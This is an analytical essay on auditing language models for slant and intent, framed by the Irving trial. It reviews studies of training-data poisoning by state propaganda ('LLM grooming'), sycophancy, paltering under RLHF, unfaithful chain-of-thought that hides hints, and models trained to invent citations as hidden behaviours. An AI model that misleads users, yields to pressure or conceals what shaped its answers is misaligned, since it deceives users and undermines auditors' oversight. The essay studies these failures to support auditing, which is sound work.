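xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries. Musk had promised that it would "purge out the propaganda" he saw in Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the two in full. Many Grokipedia entries are close copies of Wikipedia's. Overall it cited twice as many sources, but a smaller share of them were reliable by the ratings of Wikipedia's editors and an independent set of scores. It cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while English Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers among so many entries, though a careful editor would have allowed none of them as an authority.

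Researchers disagree about Grokipedia's use of scholarship. *What did Elon change?* found that it relied more heavily on academic sources than Wikipedia did. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's in the 1,000 most-revised articles. It found the same in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026, where Grokipedia's share was lower in 88% of the matched pairs. The studies covered different articles and may have classified sources differently. *Epistemic Substitution* also found that Grokipedia had fewer citations per thousand words, but its articles are much longer, so it could still have more citations in total.

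Counting sources can't show whether an entry is right. The Guardian asked Richard Evans, the historian who had examined Irving's books, to try Grokipedia. According to EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move*, he found that the entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated lies Speer had told about himself that later scholarship had corrected. Evans thought the system gave chatroom comments the same standing as serious academic work, which is a fault of method and not evidence of a motive.

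The Guardian's *White nationalist talking points and racial pseudoscience* found a more consistent lean, with entries that praised neo-Nazis and tried to revive scientific racism. The strength of this evidence depends on how the reporters chose the entries. Musk has said publicly that he wants to correct what he regards as a left-wing slant, and an owner who wants that might well produce a slant in the other direction. But that is a general aim, and the studies of sources found no specific instruction to trust Stormfront.

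### Outsiders who write what models read

People with no access to a model can still influence it by putting text where its developer will collect it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have missed most of the matches.

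To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a Meta model originally trained on little Chinese. Once it had been trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the retrained one answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Commercial models are trained on far more material, so the effect on them is likely to be smaller.

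The Chinese state certainly meant those articles to persuade, but it seems to have had newspaper readers in mind. Waight and colleagues judge that the state's influence on models has so far been unintentional.

Russia's Pravda network allegedly targets AI models themselves. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed the network in February 2024 as more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the building of a language model, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to reach human readers, a tactic that investigators have called "LLM grooming". When the researchers Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated the network's false narratives.

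The articles are numerous enough to matter if developers collect them, since they outnumber the state-scripted documents in CulturaX. But the sites' output doesn't reveal whom their operators wanted to reach, so the motive remains an inference. The one-third figure also doesn't show that models absorbed the articles in training. A chatbot with web search could have found them while answering, which would be a fault in its choice of sources, not in its weights. It could also have picked up the same story elsewhere. Ortu and colleagues cite earlier work on the war in Ukraine which suggests that models sometimes take a false claim from a reputable article and miss that the article debunks it.

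Evidence that the network tries to influence AI systems does not show that it succeeds. The one-third figure covers only answers on topics chosen for their falsehoods, and the evidence concerns propaganda in general more than history. Without waiting for proof, TildeOpen's developers excluded the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions.

### Where the evidence of intent lies

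All of these cases can be explained without supposing that the model had aims of its own. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models for experiments, but in these cases every agenda that anyone has established belonged to people who used the model to advance it. Reading the model's answers more closely will not settle what those people wanted. For example, Grok's reply about the Holocaust reads as if a denier wrote it, but it may have resulted from an instruction about South Africa.

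Evidence of intent has to come from the instructions people gave the model, the data they chose for it and the decisions they made when it went wrong. Irving's opponents needed court orders to get his diaries and letters. Some equivalent records for AI systems are already public, including China's regulations and the system prompts xAI has published since May 2025. If xAI kept a record of who changed Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, it would be better evidence of intent than any number of Grok's replies.

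## Can a slant arise without anyone intending it?

The Chinese models' refusals and Grok's replies about South Africa came from people who wanted a particular answer. But a slant can also arise without anyone intending it. Philosophers of science have explained how honest researchers can produce a slanted literature, and how false beliefs can come to seem scientific without anyone disguising them. Others have studied speakers who mislead because they don't care what is true. All of this work was originally about humans, but some of it also applies to the way developers train language models.

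### Honest researchers and a slanted literature

In the late 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, preceded most heart attacks, and many hoped that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. They disagreed about how to test this. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which was slow and expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed arrhythmias, which took only days or weeks.

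Companies that made antiarrhythmic drugs funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) emphasises that Morganroth held the same views before and after he took the companies' money. The funding helped such researchers publish a great deal, write textbooks and join government advisory panels. When Winkle found a potential for deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Suppressing arrhythmias gradually became the standard measure of success, even among researchers without industry funding. In 1989 a randomised trial, some of whose leaders were also funded by industry, showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

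The propagandist in the tobacco model selects results after scientists have produced them, whereas the drug companies selected researchers whose methods were likely to produce the results they wanted.

Holman and Bruner built a computer model to test whether funding could slant a field even if it never affected anyone's judgement. Twenty researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, they test whichever option they think is better, usually in 50 to 100 trials, and update their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. They measure success in different ways, so a drug that looks useless by one researcher's method may look good by another's. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field, with researchers who run more trials more likely to be copied.

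A company then pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. Suppose the measured success rates vary between researchers with a standard deviation of five points. About 27% of researchers would qualify, or roughly five of the 20. If everyone runs 75 trials a round, those five run a quarter of the trials and train a quarter of the newcomers. If the company pays each of them to run 100 more, they run 875 of the field's 2,000 trials and train about 44% of the newcomers. As their methods spread, more researchers qualify for funding.

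In the simulations, even a little industry funding made the researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding had a larger effect. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had no different methods to choose between.

Independent funding could make the problem worse. Suppose a public agency supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. Half of the researchers without industry money would qualify, compared with 90% of those for whom the company pays for 20 extra trials. The agency would therefore favour the researchers the company already funds. Independent funding did help when the agency ignored industry-funded trials in deciding whom to support.

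Nobody in the model lies, but the company still has a motive for the slant. The model also can't show how much selection contributed to the real disaster, in which some researchers had conflicts of interest.

### Beliefs that come to look scientific

Pseudohistorians may use footnotes to impress readers, but Blancke, Boudry and Pigliucci's *Why Do Irrational Beliefs Mimic Science?* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on intent. People hear many beliefs and pass on only some of them. They check what they hear, but few can judge specialised research, so they look for signs such as technical language, statistics and academic credentials. A version of a belief with those signs will convince more people than one without them, so it will spread further, whether or not anyone added the signs to deceive.

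In *Whence pseudoscience?*, Blancke, Boudry and Braeckman (2018) compare the process to the evolution of a frog whose bright colours scare off predators, even though the frog doesn't know what its colours do. The same process could explain why pseudohistorians so often allege a conspiracy, because a belief that includes a reason to dismiss its critics is more likely to survive criticism. Freud's suggestion that opponents of psychoanalysis were showing unconscious resistance protected psychoanalysis in this way.

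This account applies equally to believers and frauds, which is useful when nobody can tell which an author is. However, almost any feature of a popular belief can be explained afterwards as something that helped it spread. Some imitation is also deliberate rather than evolved. Blancke and colleagues acknowledge that some promoters of pseudoscience work hard to get into respectable journals, and the Abbé Terrasson invented his unpublished Egyptian memoirs.

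The case for selection may be easier to test with chatbots. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they included citations, even random ones. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings may therefore reward it for looking well documented, even if the developer only wants it to be accurate.

### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term in a 1986 essay. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes about them. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". He seems to be telling us how things are, but is really doing something else, such as trying to impress us, and doesn't care whether his statements are true.

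Philosophers have since treated pseudoscience as a kind of bullshit. One difficulty is that many pseudoscientists are sincere, and someone who has spent years looking for Atlantis presumably cares whether it existed. *Bullshit You Can Believe In*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, raises the same problem about fake news. People who believe a made-up story and repeat it are sincere, but they are still spreading bullshit. The post describes an alternative from Chris Heffer, who defines bullshit by a "reckless disregard of evidence" rather than by the speaker's state of mind, so a sincere Atlantis hunter can count as a bullshitter.

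Heffer's definition also fits Michael Bellesiles's work on Vermont, in which he counted guns using forms that had no category for guns. Neither definition captures David Irving's worst fault. The court found that he had deliberately misrepresented documents he understood, which required paying close attention to what they said.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term "bullshit" to ChatGPT in 2024. They argued that its developers designed it to produce text that looks like statements of fact, and that the program can't be concerned with truth. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries defines soft bullshit as anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing, so a model with no intentions could produce only the soft kind.

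Critics object that this makes everything a chatbot writes bullshit, including a referee's report that finds real flaws in a philosopher's draft. This is a serious problem for anyone auditing AI systems, because a label that fits every answer can't help find the bad ones. An auditor needs a measure that varies between models.

### How rewards can slant a model

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a measure and uses it to study reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common form of training, a model writes answers, people (or a program trained to imitate them) rate the answers, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

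The effect resembles industrial selection, in which no cardiologist had to change their mind. Suppose a model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and an encouraging one 20% of the time. If raters slightly prefer encouragement, each round of training might multiply the odds of an encouraging answer by 1.2. After 20 rounds, the model would give encouraging answers 91% of the time. This could happen without anyone adopting a policy of preferring encouragement to accuracy.

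The resemblance is only partial. In Holman and Bruner's model, researchers keep their methods and the field changes as people come and go, whereas training changes the AI system itself. Raters also usually have no product to promote, so a slant from training need not serve anyone's commercial interest. Such a slant may also be harder to correct, because every copy of an AI system has the same weights. Some cardiologists stayed sceptical of the drugs, but if training removes a habit of frankness, every copy loses it.

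Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta. A user wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared the model before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before and after training | Claimed the product lacked it, before and after training |
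|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5%, then 97.8% | 3.7%, then 1.2% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9%, then 84.5% | 16.8%, then 5.8% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8%, then 67.9% | 61.9%, then 25.8% |

When the assistant knew nothing, a claim either way was unfounded. Before the training, 55% of its unfounded claims favoured the product, close to an even split. Rewarding the assistant for customer satisfaction raised that share to 94%. An auditor would be right to call the assistant slanted, but wrong to infer that someone had told it to promote the products.

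The researchers also tried to find out whether the assistant believed its own claims. They asked it a multiple-choice question about each statement and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between those beliefs and the assistant's claims. The index is 1 if claims and beliefs are uncorrelated, and 0 if the claims match the beliefs perfectly or are systematically the opposite. After training, the index rose by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

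A high index shows indifference to truth, which is different from impartiality. An assistant that praised nearly every product, regardless of what it believed, would have an index close to 1 and a very strong slant.

Training also increased what Liang and colleagues call paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, and made it more harmful. Paltering is a form of selective reporting within a single answer. Their example is an adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. In their regression, paltering reduced the value users got from their decisions by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, on the study's scale, which made it worse than unverified claims.

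These results shouldn't be applied directly to today's leading models. The trained models were small and are now old, and the reward was immediate satisfaction, whereas developers can also reward accuracy. In a broader test of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were much smaller, about 8% to 10% for each kind of misleading language. Human raters also agreed little about what counted as misleading, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although the AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

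### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Shoppers generally want to hear that the cheapest product has the feature they asked for, so a sycophantic assistant will slant its answers the same way each time. Users want different answers to a political question, so sycophancy can slant one answer to the left and the next to the right.

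Liang and colleagues added a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions. The share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers with paltering rose from 0% to 19%, and the share with empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. But these figures combine both viewpoints and count misleading language, so they don't measure whether the answers moved towards the user's side.

The experiments with coding agents did measure the direction, and a belief the user mentioned only in passing had little effect. But sycophancy may be hard to find in data analysis, because the data limit what an agent can report. A question about whether a historical figure was admirable leaves a model more room to agree with the user.

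### Choosing between contradictory documents

A chatbot with web search often has to choose between sources. If it doesn't disclose that choice, its answer could be slanted even if it says nothing false about what any source contains. Assefa and Cho (2026) studied this in *Hidden Commitment*, using two very small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. They gave each model a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one example, the first document said that Ireland became independent in 1922 and the second said 1985. The model answered from the second document and didn't mention the disagreement.

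Without an instruction to point out any conflict, Qwen acknowledged the conflict in about 11% of answers. When the researchers added that instruction, it still did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 answers. In another 47%, it gave one document's answer as if there were no dispute. Many of the rest were cut off or too poor to classify.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment and updates the list layer by layer. Assefa and Cho compared these numbers for answers taken from each document and found a pattern that almost perfectly separated the two groups. Qwen originally followed Document 2 in 51.5% of test cases. Strengthening the pattern raised that share to 74.7% and reversing it lowered the share to 32.2%, while random changes to the numbers made almost no difference.

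If Qwen had a persistent agenda, it would keep choosing the same side, and the published figures don't show that it did. It followed Document 2 in 50% of cases in the original order and 52% when the researchers swapped the documents. But these figures are weak evidence. In the original order, all 500 questions produced usable answers, with exactly 250 for each document, so the researchers had probably selected a balanced set. In the swapped order, they left out 119 answers that they couldn't assign to one document.

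The totals also can't show what happened on each question. Suppose Qwen chose the first document on half the questions and the second on the other half. After the swap, the total would stay at 50% whether Qwen chose by content, which would move every choice to the other position, or by position, which would move none. Gemma may have tended more consistently to choose whichever document came second, since 163 of the 238 answers that the researchers used to find its pattern came from Document 2.

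A model that consistently favoured the second document would favour a political cause only if that cause's documents tended to come second. The questions were also short and factual, such as when the first Pokémon game came out. The results show that a model can favour one side without disclosing it, but not that it favours any particular side in a historical controversy.

### Do models have lasting aims?

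Whether a model could have a persistent agenda of its own depends partly on what kind of thing it is. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. It continues the conversation as a suitable character would, and the same model can play many characters. For example, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object for a game of twenty questions. If the user regenerates its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. If models work this way, a model's opinions may belong to the character it is playing and last only as long as it plays that character.

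Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reached a different view in 2025 after asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The larger the model, the better its choices tended to fit a single ranking. This consistency is informative because a model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would contradict itself a quarter of the time, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a forced choice can make a weak preference look firm, because the model can't answer that it has no preference. Critics also argue that such choices can depend on how the question is worded.

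The two views could both be right, because a model that developers have trained to play the same assistant in every conversation could have stable preferences and still be playing a role. Those preferences would amount to an agenda only if they also affected the model's reports without readers being told, and the model's choices between hypothetical outcomes don't show that they do.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at errors instead of preferences. They asked whether models fail in the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or unpredictably. They used a standard decomposition:

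error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. In the study, "error-incoherence" means the share of the total error that comes from variance.

For example, suppose the true effect of some policy is zero. One model estimates it as 4 in half of its runs and 6 in the other half. Its average is 5, so its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 1. Another model's estimates are split evenly between −4 and 6. Its average is 1, so its squared bias is 1 and its variance is 25. Both have a total error of 26, but variance makes up 4% of the first model's error and 96% of the second's.

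The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science, programming and AI safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even among answers to the same question, although longer answers were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as smaller models' errors, or less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

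*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique published soon afterwards, argues that this doesn't follow. A highly capable system could count as very "incoherent" if most of its few errors were random, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. One of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, still thought that a system with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance would be in a "much better position" than one with the proportions reversed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the results are also consistent with an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested.

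Even if the study's conclusion is right, high variance doesn't rule out a slant. The model that alternates between −4 and 6 still leans upwards by 1 on average. That lean is hard to see in one answer, but averaging 25 independent runs would reduce the variance from 25 to 1 and leave the bias unchanged. When Hägele and colleagues averaged more answers from o4-mini, the variance fell about as much as theory predicts and the bias didn't change.

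Their tasks were also poorly suited to finding a slant that comes from training. They note that bias can arise because a model misses its training objective, or because the objective differs from what the developers intended. They believe the second problem was negligible in their tasks, most of which had correct answers or tests that a program had to pass, but they worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant is an example, because its training rewarded user satisfaction rather than the accurate information users needed. Questions about the past often have no agreed answer, so training may reward whatever raters find convincing.

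### What "no persistent agenda" can mean

A model described as having no persistent agenda can be any of three very different systems. Suppose an auditor asks each system many questions about a dispute between sides A and B, with the user favouring A, favouring B or giving no view. The invented numbers below show the share of each system's errors that favour side A.

| System | User favours A | User favours B | User gives no view |
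|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slant that changes with the user | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Constant slant that nobody chose | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The sycophantic system misleads users on both sides. An auditor who pooled equal numbers of answers to users on each side would find that 50% favoured A, the same as for the system with no slant, because the errors cancel out. An auditor who asked every question without stating a view would also miss the problem.

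The constant slant is easy to find but hard to tell apart from a persistent agenda, because a system trained to promote side A could produce the same row of numbers. The slant might instead have come from raters' tastes or from gaps in the training texts, as Ortu and colleagues suggest for events in Guinea. If so, nobody chose it, and asking whom it benefits could lead an investigator to accuse someone who had nothing to do with it.

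Real systems may combine the two kinds of slant. If 95% of a system's errors favour A when the user does, and 55% favour A when the user prefers B, the average is 75%. The system leans towards A overall, and the user's view moves that percentage 20 points in either direction.

A constant slant can also become intentional without any change in the model. If a developer measures the slant, understands how it misleads people and keeps it because users like the answers, the developer has chosen it. To establish this, an investigator would need to know what the developer had measured and when.

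## Which of the court's tests still work when the author is a language model?

An investigator who can't obtain a developer's records has to infer intent from the author's conduct, as Gray did when Irving denied slanting anything. Gray's six grounds relied on assumptions about Irving that an auditor can't make about a language model: that he was one man, knew his subject, could be expected to know why he had written a passage, and had a life outside his books.

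### Convergence and the question of who the author is

The court could count Irving's errors together because one person had made them all, but the errors an auditor collects from a chatbot may have several authors. A name such as Claude covers many versions, each with its own weights. Companies that build products on a version add their own system prompts, and each user adds a conversation that can change the answer.

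Even neighbouring versions of a model can behave very differently, so an auditor who mixes their answers may describe neither version accurately. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven commercial models whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. They then replayed each exchange with and without an objection from the user, and compared how often the model changed its verdict. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than with no objection, and the older Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict 2.9 points more often. When the user mildly questioned the verdict without proposing another, the increases were 4.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6.

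What counts as one author depends on whom the auditor suspects of introducing the slant. If the auditor suspects the developer, they should hold the model version fixed and vary the system prompt, the users and the wording, because a slant that survives all those changes probably comes from the weights. If they suspect a company that built a product on the model, the author is the version together with that company's system prompt, and the auditor should compare it with the same version without the prompt. In both cases, the auditor should analyze answers to users with different opinions separately, because sycophantic slants in opposite directions could cancel out if the answers were combined. The auditor also has to record the version and date of every answer, since a company can change the model or the prompt during an audit.

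A model can write more in an afternoon than Irving did in forty years, so an auditor will rarely run short of text. Independent errors are harder to find, because a model that gives the same wrong date 50 times has made only one mistake. To find them, the auditor needs to ask many different questions.

Gray also assumed that honest errors would scatter. A model's errors can lean heavily one way even when nobody wants them to, and the best evidence comes from references to works that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million research papers. Some titles had always been untraceable, usually because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, but the share rose sharply after chatbots came into use. Attributing the increase to language models, the researchers estimated that four large collections of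 papers would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

Many invented references named real researchers, who had published 68.8% more and been cited 58.3% more than the researchers named in comparable genuine references. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names, though Zhao and colleagues call that evidence only suggestive. These errors are one-sided and extremely numerous, but it is hard to think of anyone who would have planned them. A more likely cause is that famous names appear more often in the text models train on. Errors that lean the same way therefore remain good evidence that a model is slanted, but they are much weaker evidence of intent than they were against Irving.

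### Errors too gross to be innocent

Irving's gross errors suggested intent because he was an expert who knew better. Language models also have a great deal of knowledge, but they make gross errors that serve no purpose. They have routinely invented sources, which a historian would have trouble explaining as an accident. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, most of them small or now old, for references in four academic fields and checked the results against three scholarly databases. The share of references that had no match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates slightly overstate how often the models invented references, because 8 of 75 supposedly invented ones turned out to be real when Naser had another model search for them.

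The pattern of invented references suggests that models produce them because they lack knowledge and are complying with the request. When Naser put the same questions without requesting references, the models supplied none in 3,030 answers. Every model invented more references when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones, which is consistent with its training data containing less about recent works. Instructions can also lead a model to make things up. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that invented a file name because its system prompt required a reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing.

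Leading models now invent far fewer sources, at least on some tasks. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 sections it cited and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. A group of small Thai models, which rarely or never used their search tool, invented between 2.0% and 23.8% of theirs. Supplying the sources helps even older models. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave eleven models a set of papers to cite from, and none invented more than 1.2% of its references on average. Medicine may be harder. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) covers models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

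Invented sources become more surprising as they become rarer, but a surprising error still needn't have a motive. The auditor should check whether the inventions cluster. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hidden behaviours, includes models trained to invent citations about AI safety when asked for sources. Any one of those citations could pass for an ordinary error. An auditor could detect the trained habit only by comparing a model's citations about AI safety with its citations about other subjects. In a historical dispute, the auditor would compare the sources the model invents for each side.

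Most of the documents Irving cited were real, but he misdescribed them. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a real reference attached to the wrong claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations from AI agents answering biomedical research questions. About 35 of the identifiers (0.7%) were invented, but 15.9% of the citations led to the wrong paper. Most of the citations came from one model, DeepSeek-V4, and the average of the models' individual rates is higher, at about 30%. A reader who checks only that a source exists will miss these errors. Nothing suggests that they were deliberate, but an auditor can still sort them by the side they favour.

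### Explanations under questioning

Irving's weak excuses counted against him because people usually know their own reasons, so a weak excuse suggests that they are hiding the real reason. But a model's account of its reasons may have little to do with what produced its answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this record may not show an investigator what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as somebody's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is no sign that the reasoning is complete. When further training rewarded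 models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the main experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for one of DeepSeek's newer models. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion, the average was 53.9%. When a user's view sways an answer, an auditor would therefore learn this from the reasoning only about half the time.

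Young also searched for words that acknowledge a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, an auditor who can read the reasoning will learn more than a reader who sees only the answer. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

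*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found the same problem in ordinary test questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but still had the problem.

All this concerns reasoning that comes before an answer, whereas Irving was questioned afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model knows, looking back, why it wrote something, using two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour, and trained the other to make the same predictions from the same data. If a model had some private knowledge of its workings, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but it didn't. An earlier study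 with planted hints did find such an advantage, and larger models may differ, so the question isn't settled. But if the result holds, cross-examining a model about its errors is like questioning another model that has been given the same information about its behaviour.

Training a model to explain itself doesn't clearly help. In the same study, trained explanations helped weak models predict the behavior of the model being explained, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The quality of a model's explanation is therefore only weak evidence of whether its analysis is slanted.

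Unlike Gray, an auditor can change the supposed cause of an error and see whether the error goes away. Karvonen and colleagues noticed that in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An AI investigator found this automatically, for about $1 to $2 per behaviour studied. If a model left out a witness's testimony and gave Irving's excuse that it was too long, an auditor could cut the testimony to one sentence and see whether the model then included it.

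### Double standards

The test for double standards is easier to apply to a language model, because the evidence is how the author treated the documents, not what he remembers or admits. An auditor can give a model the same document with the sides swapped, which removes real differences between the sources, such as the fact that Irving had met many of Hitler's adjutants.

A double standard still doesn't show where the slant came from. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the agents' double standards came from personas the researchers had written. Gray could infer Irving's beliefs directly from Irving's double standards, but an auditor of a model has to find out who supplied the belief.

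### Concessions under pressure

Before the trial, Irving had called the conclusions of the Leuchter report irrefutable. Its author, Fred Leuchter, who built and installed execution equipment, had denied that there were gas chambers at Auschwitz. In court, Irving agreed without much protest that the vast majority of Leuchter's findings were wrong. Gray took such concessions as a sign that Irving had been willing to assert things he must have known the evidence contradicted. The inference works because people in Irving's position don't usually give up a claim without good reason, but language models often do.

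*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model may change its answer. In "unsupported yielding", it gives up a correct answer because a user objects without offering new information. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Only rational updating resembles what Gray thought he was seeing. Training a model not to yield can also make it worse at rational updating, as the paper's title indicates.

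When challenged, small models are more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that objections made a Qwen model and a Llama model switch from a right answer to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. The same objections moved them from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. *Not One Belief* (2026) also found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers, while neither challenges nor repeated questions led them to correct wrong ones. If a question had only two possible answers and the rates from the first paper held, a retraction would be about three times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one, so it would be evidence that the original answer was right.

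Some larger models behave differently. Huang and Zhang gave six of their eleven models an arithmetic problem that required tracking two counters through many rounds and saying whether one had passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reworked the problem under most of the polite objections. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Sonnet changed its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones.

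Claude Haiku 4.5, under the same pressure, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, usually with no working. In one case it had worked through 54 rounds and reached the correct side of the threshold. When the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and switched sides with a new, incorrect value. The two models would look alike in a log that recorded only changed answers.

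Models may be especially likely to yield to users on historical controversies where they have no firm answer. Huang and Zhang found this pattern with moral stories, where users swayed models most when the models' own repeated answers were already divided. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was most evenly split, a fairly confident user raised its rate of changed verdicts by nearly 92 points, compared with 25.5 overall. Models also differ in how easily they yield, and Claude Opus 5 hardly moved on any of the stories.

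Keeping an answer when challenged isn't a reliable sign that the answer is right, either. The researchers replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers in the arithmetic problem with text of their own. Bare challenges got the model to abandon the wrong conclusion much less often when that text contained a full derivation with one corrupted step than when it gave only the wrong value. A written argument seems to make the model less likely to abandon a conclusion, whether or not the argument is sound.

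An auditor who uses concessions as evidence should therefore raise the same empty objection against answers known to be correct. If the model abandons those answers just as readily, its concessions carry no information. A concession is better evidence when it comes with a new calculation or a newly quoted document that the auditor can check.

The court also held it against Irving that he took back concessions. A model often returns to its original answer in the next conversation only because it has no record of the concession.

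### Outside evidence

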